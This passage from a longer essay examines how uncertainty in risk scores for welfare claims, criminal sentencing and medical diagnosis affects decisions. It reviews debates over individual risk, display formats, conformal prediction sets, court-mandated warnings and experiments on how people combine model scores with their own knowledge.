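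Ambiguity also varied by group in the rearrest data, from 39% for African Americans and 49% for white people to 98% for Hispanic people. In experiments with artificial data, ambiguity was higher in minority groups and among unusual cases close to the line between yes and no.

Models can disagree like this without anyone having made a mistake. Of the welfare office's 200 claims at 0.30, half came from single parents and half from pensioners. Suppose that half of each group's claims are new.

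| Overpaid | New claims | Old claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 32 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Pensioners | 13 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 15 of 100 |
| All | 45 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 60 of 200 |

One developer builds a model that uses only household type, and another builds one that uses only the age of the claim. Both models are calibrated and rank claims equally well, and each gives 100 claims a score of 0.45 and 100 a score of 0.15. A pensioner with a new claim gets 0.15 from one model and 0.45 from the other. A model that uses both details gives 0.26, but that score is based on only 50 claims and has an interval of 0.16 to 0.40. With ten such details instead of two, most combinations would have hardly any past cases.

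### Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

Forensic psychologists and statisticians have argued for years over whether an interval can apply to an individual. The dispute began over tools such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Its data covered 618 people, 192 of whom were violent again. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke published two intervals for each category, one for the group and one for the individual. They calculated the group interval with Wilson's formula, using the number of people in the category as n. For the individual interval, they used the same formula and observed rate but set n to 1.

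In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) recalculated the group intervals by fitting one curve through all nine categories, assuming that risk rises steadily from each category to the next. Three of the categories show how the new intervals differ from the original ones.

| VRAG category | Violent again | Group interval | "Individual" interval (n = 1) | Group interval from the curve |
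|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 71 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 5 | 41 of 116 | 0.27–0.44 | 0.03–0.91 | 0.27–0.35 |
| 8 | 22 of 29 | 0.58–0.88 | 0.12–0.99 | 0.66–0.80 |

Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. This mattered because US courts hear such estimates when they decide whether to confine sex offenders who have served their sentences.

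Critics first objected to setting n to 1 in the formula. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, argued that the formula is meaningless unless n is the number of people used to calculate the rate. Imrey and Dawid point out that a sample of one with a rate of 35% would require about a third of a person to reoffend. Even with a real sample of one, the formula's supposed 95% interval contains a true risk of 20% only 80% of the time.

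Hart and his co-authors used the example of a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The chance of winning is 75%, but they gave an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, replies that the player knows what is in the deck, so there is no doubt that the probability is 75%. The player is unsure only about the next card, which is outcome uncertainty, and Hart and his co-authors wrongly presented this as doubt about the probability.

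Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008), in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?*, defended the VRAG, which they had helped to develop, with a weaker argument. They said the right measure of precision was the standard error of measurement, by which an offender has less than a 5% chance of being placed more than one category away from the correct one. This suggests that assessors fill in the form consistently, but it has no bearing on whether the category's rate is right for the offender. Hart and his co-authors could fairly answer that they had been writing about the probabilities, not the raw scores.

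In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) conceded some criticisms of their method but kept their conclusion. They wrote that if the margins of error for individuals were not large, they were "either unknown or incalculable", which was just as bad. In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, Hart and Cooke (2013) used logistic regression on data from 90 sex offenders and again found wide intervals. Imrey and Dawid show that these intervals applied to the whole group of people with the same score. They were wide because only 16 of the 90 had reoffended, and more data would narrow them.

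"Incalculable" was nevertheless correct, and Imrey and Dawid give the clearest reason why. Consider two hypothetical populations, one in which everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending and another in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If we draw two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that exactly one does is 0.48 and that neither does is 0.16. However large the sample, as long as each person contributes a single outcome, the data can't show whether the members of a group share one risk or have very different ones. A doctor can estimate a patient's own rate of migraines or seizures by watching that patient over many months, but a court can't release an offender repeatedly to estimate a rate of reoffending.

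Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individual risk, which belongs to one person and may differ from everybody else's, from an individualised risk, which is the rate in a group that shares the person's recorded details. Every risk score is an individualised risk. The statisticians are right about the arithmetic, and right that a group's rate can be precise and useful for a decision about one member. Hart and his colleagues are right that nobody can calculate how far a particular offender departs from the group. An official who sees "0.30 (0.29–0.31)" should not conclude that the claimant's own risk lies between 0.29 and 0.31. But this doesn't mean courts should drop the tools, because a psychiatrist's opinion has no calculable margin of error for the individual either.

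### Which group does a person belong to?

The dispute arises from what philosophers call the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and statistics alone does not determine which rate is the person's risk. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail this one. Similarly, the risk for the pensioner with a new claim could be 0.15, the rate for pensioners, or 0.45, the rate for new claimants.

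Using more details to fit the score to one person shrinks the group it is based on, until only that person is left and there is no rate to observe. There is also little evidence that the rate would stabilize as details are added. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information behind it, and denies that objective individual risks exist. Two different scores for the same person can both be right if they use different information. Among claims that score 0.30 on a few details, the scores based on fuller records will vary, but they will average 0.30.

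He advises using the fullest information that still allows forecasts to be checked against outcomes. For courts, he suggests, this may mean a short list of characteristics, perhaps fixed by statute. The scores would be less sharp, but people could test them. Someone could then appeal on the ground that the list left out a relevant fact about the case, but they would have to show that it did. Judging such appeals would give the overseer a definite task that more data on other people couldn't replace.

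### When score uncertainty should change a decision

In some decisions the interval should make no difference. Suppose that suspending a sound claim costs a, that continuing to pay an overpaid one costs b, and that the official must choose now. If p is the uncertain probability of overpayment and E[p] is the average of its plausible values, weighted by how likely each is, then

expected cost of suspending = a(1 − E[p])

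expected cost of continuing = b E[p]

The decision depends only on the average risk. A claim whose risk is certainly 0.30 and a claim whose risk is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50 therefore call for the same decision. Mossman and Sellke make this point about confining offenders. Even if the cut-off lies inside the interval around the estimated risk, it is sensible to act according to which side of the cut-off the best estimate falls on. Mossman illustrates this with two sisters who bet on which mint made the next penny from a jar. Each sets her price for a ticket at her best estimate of the share of pennies from a given mint, and a wider interval would give her no reason to change it.

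Uncertainty can still change the best estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives a risk of 0.051, but the average over the refitted models is 0.047, so he would decline the biopsy if he used the average. The effect is small because a man that close to his own cut-off is nearly indifferent between the options and loses little by choosing the wrong one.

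An official who can find out more before deciding can avoid errors even when the interval around the score is narrow. Suppose 300 claims each have a score of 0.30, based on 10,000 past cases, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.31. Of the claimants, 100 have a second job that the model has no record of and a risk of 0.80, while the other 200 have a risk of 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no further inquiry, the office pays all 300 claims and misses 90 overpayments. If an official phones each claimant, learns about the second jobs and suspends those 100 claims, the office wrongly suspends 20 claims and misses 10 overpayments, making 30 errors instead of 90. A narrow interval is no reason to skip further inquiry, because it reflects how many similar cases the office has seen, not how much the office could still learn about this one.

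A wide interval may also lead an office to check more claims of a rare kind before it sets a policy for them, or to send those claims to a person. It may lead a doctor to set the score aside. In the chemotherapy study, the researchers identified patients whose intervals crossed the cut-off of 0.2 and suggested getting more information before classifying them. Riley and colleagues add that the same interval can matter to one patient and not to another. If the risk of prostate cancer is 0.005 with an interval of 0.001 to 0.10, a frail man of 85 might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might ask for further tests. The younger man's worry about the upper limit is useful because he can do something to resolve it. One member of a patient group asked whether it matters how sure the doctor is of the outcome if there is only one treatment.

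An official's own experience should count for more when the score rests on fewer past cases. Suppose an official has handled 10 claims just like the present one, none of them in the model's data, and 7 turned out to be overpaid. If the score of 0.30 rests on 20 past cases, adding the official's 10 gives 13 overpaid claims out of 30, or 0.43. If it rests on 10,000, adding them gives 3,007 out of 10,010, and the estimate stays at 0.30. This assumes that the 10 claims are a fair sample and not just the ones the official remembers.

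## How the display affects what people understand

If the screen shows that a score is based on only 20 past cases, an official can take that into account. Screens in medicine seldom show this kind of uncertainty. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed papers on 130 tools that developers had put into clinical use or released to the public. The output of 90 tools expressed uncertainty in some form, but 68 of these gave just a probability such as "risk = 70%", which conveys uncertainty about the outcome but not about the score itself. Only six tools put an interval around a probability or score. The developers of only one tool, which can answer "unsure", tested how its uncertain outputs affected decisions.

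There are many alternatives to a bare probability. Take a welfare claim with a score of 0.30 that rests on 20 past cases. The official's screen could show it in any of these ways:

| Display | What the official sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 30% | What it is 30% of; how many past cases lie behind it |
| Frequency | "Of 100 claims like this one, 30 are overpaid" | How many past cases lie behind it |
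| Decile | 8 out of 10 | The probability |
| Category | Medium risk | The probability; where the category begins and ends |
| Colour | Yellow | The probability; what the colour stands for |
| Verbal phrase | "May well be overpaid" | A meaning that all readers share |
| Interval | 30% (15–52%) | What sets this claim apart from others like it |
| Prediction set | "Overpaid or sound" | Which of the two is likelier |
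| Written warning | 30%, with a note that the score rests on group data | How far to adjust the score |

### Percentages, frequencies and deciles

A percentage is compact, and an official can use it to work out how many flags are wrong. But, as with the chance of rain, readers have to infer what it is a percentage of. Gray and colleagues give the example of BASH-GN, a tool for sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep). It displays results such as "30.9% - low risk", which a doctor could take to mean 31% of similar patients or 31% of this patient's nights.

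A frequency avoids the confusion by naming the group, as in "out of 100 patients like this one, 31 have sleep apnoea on at least some nights". Some tools also draw the frequency as an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones highlighted. QRISK3, a British calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, combines a percentage, a sentence about 100 people and an icon array. Gray and colleagues see a clear benefit in frequencies and icon arrays, but add that the best format depends on the reader's skill with numbers. They also object that a frequency directs attention to the average of 100 patients when the doctor has to decide about one. This objection applies equally to a percentage, which describes the same group without mentioning it.

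QRISK3 also compares the patient's risk with that of a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity. This relative risk shows how unusual the patient is but not how large the risk is. A relative risk of 4 could mean 2% compared with 0.5%, or 80% compared with 20%.

A decile gives a case's rank instead of its probability. To calculate deciles, the welfare office would sort its 1,000 claims by score and divide them into ten groups of 100, breaking ties at random. Group 10 would contain the claims at 0.70, groups 8 and 9 those at 0.30, and groups 1 to 7 those at 0.05. Claims in groups 1 and 7 would look far apart despite having the same risk. A claim in group 8 would be six times as likely to be overpaid as one in group 7, although their deciles look similar.

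Deciles help an inspector who has time for 100 files pick the riskiest ones, but they are of little use to someone deciding whether to suspend a payment, because they show how a claim ranks rather than how risky it is. If simpler forms cut every claim's risk to a tenth of its present level, the top 100 claims would still score 10 out of 10, even though their risk would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.07.

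### How a probability becomes "high risk"

To turn probabilities into categories, a developer has to choose where one category ends and the next begins. Three common-sense rules put the welfare office's claims in different categories:

| Rule | Claims at 0.05 | Claims at 0.30 | Claims at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: low below 0.50, high above 0.75 | low | low | medium |
| Rank: the top 10% are high, the next 20% medium | low | medium | high |
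| Comparison with the average risk of 0.165 | below average | above average | above average |

The first rule comes from a tool in Gray and colleagues' review, and they call its boundaries arbitrary. Only 35 of the papers explained how the tool assigned categories, and the boundaries were arbitrary in 17 of those. Another 11 used the boundaries that did best on a statistical measure of performance, which need not match the risk at which a doctor should act. A surgical calculator in the review uses the third rule, with red for above-average risk, yellow for average and green for low.

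When a tool assigns labels by rank or by comparison with the average, "high" means high compared with other people. The risk itself can still be small if the outcome is rare, as violent rearrest before trial is. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, cite a US tool with a base rate of 3.8%. At that rate, four times the average risk is only about 15%.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit organisations, warns in *Requirement 4* of its standards for risk tools in US courts that judges might assume that risk categories are equal in size and cover the whole range of risk. On a five-level scale, level 1 would then mean a risk of 0 to 20% and level 5 a risk of 80 to 100%. But in a study of the Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool, only 35% of defendants at the highest level missed court or had a new arrest before trial. Taken separately, the risks of missing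 court and of rearrest at every level fell within the range that readers would expect of level 1. The categories in Colorado's pretrial tool differ in width, with the lowest covering 0 to 17 points and the highest 51 to 82. Even in the highest category, 51% of defendants came to court.

Labels from different tools are also hard to compare. Greene and colleagues describe the 2018 case *State v. Gordon*, in which a report to the court rated a man "high-risk" for another sexual offence on a tool with three categories and "average risk" on a tool with five. A judge who sees only the labels cannot tell whether the tools gave different estimates of his risk or divided the same range of risk into different categories.

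Colours divide the range in the same way, but a colour can mean different things in different tools. In the surgical calculator, green means a low risk. Another tool in Gray and colleagues' review uses greener shades for smaller margins of error. A doctor who uses both could mistake a precisely estimated high risk for a low one.

### How jurors and clinicians read numbers and labels

Judges and forensic practitioners tend to prefer categories, which have some merit. *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes an experiment with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. They read about an offender who scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. The score was presented as a category, a relative risk or a rate of reoffending. Only the people who saw a category rated the high scorer as more of a risk than the low scorer.

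Participants shown the numbers thus did not see a difference that the tool had found. A juror may not know whether a given rate of reoffending is high or low for such offenders, and a label provides that comparison. But the label also made participants see the high scorer as much riskier than the other two groups did. It worked less well for the low scorer, whose result participants tended to call unimportant and hard to understand, especially when it was given as a category or a relative risk.

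Risk labels without numbers can badly mislead people. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, 155 former jurors judged a hypothetical defendant. Those told only that he was a "medium risk", or only what interventions he needed, severely overestimated the likelihood of violence. Those given a rate of reoffending made lower estimates. Adding visual aids or examples of base rates to the number made no further difference. *Base Rate Information Improves Risk Estimation of Laypeople and Experts* (2026) is more hopeful about base rates, so whether they help is still an open question.

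Professionals also disagree about what verbal terms for risk mean, as a questionnaire study of 60 forensic clinicians found. The clinicians' verbal ratings of one group of violent offenders shifted when they compared it with another group. Adding a verbal term to a probability had no effect on their hypothetical decisions.

These experiments support the rule that a label should never appear without its number. For the welfare claim, "30%, against an average of 16.5%" would give the official the comparison that a label provides, without the exaggeration. The official may need that help less than a juror, who reads about only one defendant. A caseworker who sees hundreds of scores and learns how the claims turned out can develop a sense of what 0.30 means.

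### Adding uncertainty to a model's advice

In a second group of experiments, people saw a model's answer with or without a measure of its uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) recruited 445 people online to classify individuals from census, credit and school records, for example by whether a student would pass a course. Each person made 40 choices between two options. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy a great deal. Seeing the uncertainty as well improved it a little more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and people who saw it had a better sense of when they were right.

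The researchers then gave 600 more people one of four displays, which showed either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, drawn as a needle or as a plot of dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four. Under Partnership on AI's *Requirement 5*, courts should not use a risk tool unless it provides good measures of its certainty. A judge who reads "60%" should be able to see whether the tool supports a range of 55 to 65% or 30 to 90%. But Marusich and colleagues' second experiment suggests that showing the range may not change what people decide.

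That result is unsurprising, because the participants had to choose immediately and could not look for more information. The experiment does not show whether an interval would help an official who can phone the claimant.

The wording of an interval also needs care. Partnership on AI suggests telling judges that an individual's chance of reoffending is 80% likely to be between 20% and 50%. A judge would naturally take this to be the defendant's own risk rather than a rate for similar people. The organisation considers how to display uncertainty an open problem. It proposes training users with simulated cases and studying whether error bands make judges more or less inclined to overrule a prediction.

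Other researchers have found that the format of a confidence score affects when people follow the model. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) showed 50 lay people 15 pictures of skin marks, three of them cancerous. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the model's answer and could switch to it. One group saw no measure of confidence, a second saw the model's raw confidence ("82"), and a third saw a calibrated figure ("72"). The fourth saw the calibrated figure expressed as a frequency: in 100 samples like this, the model would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those would be benign. Only this group switched more often when the model was more confident.

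The fourth display did more than restate the third as frequencies, so the result may not show that frequencies work better. If a confidence of 0.72 is calibrated, about 72 of 100 such cases are benign, not 51. The researchers got 51 by multiplying 100 by 0.72 twice. People may have responded to the extra, lower number, or to a longer sentence that took more thought. Each group also had only about a dozen people.

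None of the displays protected people from the model's mistakes. When participants had the right answer and the model had the wrong one, they switched to the wrong answer 44% of the time without a confidence figure and 50 to 61% of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the problem was that the model could give a wrong answer with high confidence. It classified one cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 0.94, although 86% of participants had recognised the cancer on their own.

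Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared decimals with traffic lights. They asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by choosing from eight ready-made replies that a system had ranked. For two of the ten emails, the system put the correct reply in second place. On these two the formats had opposite effects:

| Scores of the wrong and the right reply | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
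|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first case, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the correct reply. In the second, with two yellow lights, users had to choose for themselves, whereas the decimals still favoured the wrong reply. Both explanations are plausible, but the emails also differed in difficulty, and two emails are too few to separate the effect of the display from that of difficulty.

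The results of these experiments conflict partly because a measure of uncertainty helps only if it is high where the model is wrong. Before showing participants anything, Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to check that their measure separated the model's correct predictions from its errors. The skin-cancer model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors because it was high for some of them. A welfare office cannot run Marusich and colleagues' check on a new claim, because it does not yet know the true answer.

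The experiments also differ in whether people could improve on the model's predictions. Marusich and colleagues gave participants the same facts as the model, which was right in 76 to 88% of cases. If both kinds of error count equally, most people would have done best to copy the model every time. Only 2 of 150 people did better than the model when they saw its predictions alone, and 7 of 148 did so when they also saw the uncertainty. In the skin-cancer task, people saw some things that the model missed, so a good display could have helped them decide when to trust their own judgment.

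Third, the researchers counted different things as success. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a frequency display made people's trust better match the model's reliability but did not improve their decisions. They also cite a study in which stating a model's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a yes/no task, which is no better than chance. According to Markus and colleagues, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that people had to slow down to process uncertainty, which may help only those who have time to think. Almost all the participants in these experiments were lay people whose choices had no consequences for anyone, so the results may not apply to a caseworker with many cases waiting.

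### Prediction sets

A model can also express uncertainty by listing the answers that it can't rule out. A prediction set C(X) is a list of possible outcomes for a case with recorded details X. Its designer chooses an error rate α and builds the sets so that they contain the true outcome Y at least 1 − α of the time:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This property is called coverage. With α = 0.10, at least 90% of the sets contain the truth. The usual way to achieve it is conformal prediction, which works with any model as long as the new cases come from the same population as the past cases used to set it up. Suppose the welfare office has 1,000 past claims with known outcomes, distributed as in its original table. It would proceed as follows:

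1. For each past claim, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A sound claim with a score of 0.30 gets 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and an overpaid claim with the same score gets 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is the 901st. There are 665 results of 0.05, 210 of 0.30, 90 of 0.70 and 35 of 0.95, so the 901st is 0.70.
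3. For each new claim, list every outcome for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.70. In other words, list every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30.

A claim scored 0.05 gets the set "sound". Claims scored 0.30 and 0.70 both get "overpaid or sound". Because these are the only two possible outcomes, that set excludes nothing and amounts to "cannot tell". The official would see the same display for both claims, although the second is more than twice as likely to be overpaid. If the office lowered its target from 90% to 85%, the threshold in the third step would fall to 0.30 and every claim would get a single answer. Those answers would match the flags from a cut-off of 0.5.

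Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people in nine groups of 50. Participants chose from 10 or 20 options to identify objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list.

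On all three tasks, people did better with conformal sets than with lists of three, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. For the comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers and helped most when they contained only one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing people one answer when the model was most certain.

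The trial is good evidence that varying the length of a list helps, but it gives only limited support for human oversight. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help (67.2% for the comments). For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and bandages, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help. Cresswell and colleagues did not show anyone the model's probabilities, so the trial did not test whether a set is more useful than a score.

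*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that coverage does not correspond to what a decision-maker is trying to achieve. Coverage is an average over all cases and is not guaranteed for any particular case or kind of case. The welfare office's sets contain the truth for 965 of the 1,000 claims, above the 90% target, but for only 130 of the 165 overpaid claims (79%). The other 35 overpaid claims are in the lowest band, where the official sees "sound".

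A set also doesn't rank the outcomes it lists. "Overpaid or sound" gives no probability for comparing the expected costs of suspending and continuing a payment, and the paper concludes that the best use of a conformal set is underdefined. An official could treat the listed outcomes as equally likely, guard against the worse one or ignore the set, and the coverage guarantee doesn't indicate which to choose. The paper acknowledges that a set may be better than a single answer with a confidence figure at conveying that several answers fit the evidence. That advantage is slight for a yes/no outcome, though. The office can also derive the sets from the scores, but the sets alone are not enough to reconstruct the scores.

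### Written warnings

A warning leaves the score as it is and adds advice on how to read it. The best-known example comes from *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Before sentencing Eric Loomis, the judge had received a report with scores from COMPAS. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the report presented them as three bar charts, all of which showed a high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that a court should never consider such scores in sentencing. The Supreme Court disagreed, but it required every report that contains them to carry a written notice. In the text of the opinion that California Courts (2024) reproduces, the notice has five cautions:

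- The developer has treated COMPAS as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs factors or determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.
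- The developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The notice must also state limits on how the scores may be used. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also may not be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

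The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. This is hard for the cautions to do because none contains a quantity. Judges learn that the scores may overstate the risk of minority defendants, but not by how much. They also learn that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, which leaves them unable to tell whether its scores are too high or too low there. The caution about group data applies to every risk score, so it gives no reason to trust one less than another. The notice also omits how many people rated "high" go on to reoffend, the fact that would help judges most in reading a bar with that label. The court did say that the cautions should change as new evidence arrives, for example from a validation study in Wisconsin.

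Experiments give little reason to think such notices work. In one, 225 online workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They were 51.0% accurate when they saw COMPAS scores and 53.5% accurate when they also saw a caution modelled on the court's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports a larger test of the Wisconsin warnings. According to the Max Planck Law summary, 878 Americans with jury experience judged 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants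 how inaccurate the machine's predictions were.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača could change people's decisions only by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback on each case and payment for correct answers. People then followed the machine's advice less often, but they rejected it more when it was closer to the truth.

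## How people combine the score with what they know

An official who understands the score still has to combine it with everything else in the file. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, which works with odds: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A score of 0.70 means odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.3. If R is the score and E is the new evidence, then by Bayes' rule

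P(Y = 1 | R, E) / P(Y = 0 | R, E) = [R / (1 − R)] × [P(E | Y = 1, R) / P(E | Y = 0, R)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio again, this time for the new evidence among claims with the same score.

Suppose a claimant with a score of 0.70 produces a letter from an employer confirming the declared hours, and such letters are seven times as common among sound claims as among overpaid ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/7, so the odds of overpayment fall from 2.33 to 0.33 and the risk falls to 0.25. Counting 100 claims with this score gives the same answer. If 7 of the 70 overpaid claims and 21 of the 30 sound ones come with a letter, then 7 of the 28 claims with letters are overpaid, which is 25%. Of the 72 claims without a letter, 63 are overpaid, or 88%. An office that asked for letters and resumed payment on those 28 claims would make 16 errors, compared with 30 if it withheld payment on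 all 100. The score alone could not produce this improvement because it is the same for every claim in the group.

The calculation goes wrong if the model has already used what the letter contains. Suppose the tax authority sends employers' figures to the office and the model takes them into account. A score of 0.70 is then the risk given that the employer confirms the hours. The letter adds no information, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1, and an official who lowers the risk to 0.25 has counted the same fact twice. If the model uses only some of the letter's content, the right answer usually lies between 0.25 and 0.70. The official therefore needs to know both what went into the score and how strong the letter is as evidence. Few offices could estimate that strength without counting letters in their past cases.

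### When people have little to add

Experiments on risk scores often give people almost the same information as the model. In Green and Chen (2019), *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, 1,156 people recruited online estimated the chance that a US defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person read 40 short profiles, answered in steps of 10% and earned more for better estimates. The measure of quality was 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect estimate gets 1, and an answer of 50% always gets 0.75.

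| What people saw | Quality, defendants | Quality, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Profile first, then the score, with a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Profile and score, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (The score alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The score helped people, but they did worse with it than the score did alone. They also did no better than someone who answered 30% every time, which would have earned about 0.78 for defendants and 0.81 for loans. The average risk in both samples was close to 30%.

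Participants in Green and Chen's experiment could have done well by copying the score. The model had used everything in the loan profiles, and everything in the defendants' profiles except race and gender, so participants had little to add. Anyone who raised an estimate because of a defendant's earlier arrests was counting those arrests twice. Green and Chen tried to prevent this double counting in another group by listing the details that had raised or lowered the score, but the list did not make people more accurate.

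People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. Even their first estimates were better than those of people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned what risks to expect from the scores on earlier cases. This order also reduced a racial disparity. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, those who saw it before making an estimate moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants but 12% for white defendants. Among people who made their own estimate first, the gap was 7 percentage points instead of 38.

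Telling participants how each case turned out made their estimates worse. Each outcome is a yes or a no, and after seeing the first one, many participants moved their estimates towards 0% and 100%. Caseworkers may therefore not learn what a score of 0.30 means by seeing results. An office might do better to tell them that 30 of the last 100 claims scored at 0.30 were overpaid, though the experiment did not test such summaries.

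Green and Chen also checked whether people relied more on the score in the cases where it was more accurate. Participants did so in only one of ten comparisons, and in three they relied on it less. This is a demanding test, because it measures each score's accuracy against a single outcome. A score of 0.30 counts as inaccurate if the defendant then misses court, even if the risk really was 30%. Participants also had almost no information that could have helped them predict this. The result is therefore weak evidence about a caseworker who can learn more by telephoning the claimant.

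In a smaller experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer, then chose whether to keep it or use the model's, which only some of them could see. Half also learned how often the model was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10. They switched to the model's answer more often when that figure was high, as they should have, but their final answers were no more accurate than the other participants'.

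The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and participants did no better than the model even where its confidence was lowest. When its confidence was high, participants seldom disagreed with it, so relying on it more changed few answers. Some participants knew the person's marital status, which their model lacked, and this made no difference either, but adding that detail to a model raised its accuracy only from 83% to 84%. Showing a model's confidence can help people rely on it in the right cases, but they also need to know something useful about the other cases.

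### Radiologists with extra information

Radiologists often have useful information beyond the X-ray itself. A shadow on a chest X-ray could be pus, blood or other fluid, and a patient's cough makes pneumonia more likely. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 227 professional radiologists could combine such information with a model's probabilities. The radiologists examined X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with and without the model's probabilities, and with and without the clinical history, which the model never used. Some assessed the same patient with and without the model's help, in most cases at least two weeks apart, so that the researchers could see how the probabilities changed their assessments.

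Many lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that radiologists tend to share, but the results were similar when the researchers constructed the standard in several other ways.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. A statistical combination of the model's probabilities and the radiologists' own reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the model's probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the model's but did not improve them on average. Their estimates improved when the model predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain.

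To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give the wrong weight to each source:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined the two perfectly would have b = d = 1, and would calculate the likelihood ratio in light of what they had already seen on the X-ray. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. If a radiologist thinks a condition has a 50% chance of being present, and the prediction should multiply the odds by 9, the radiologist should move to 90%. With a weight of 0.26 on the prediction, they move only to 64%.

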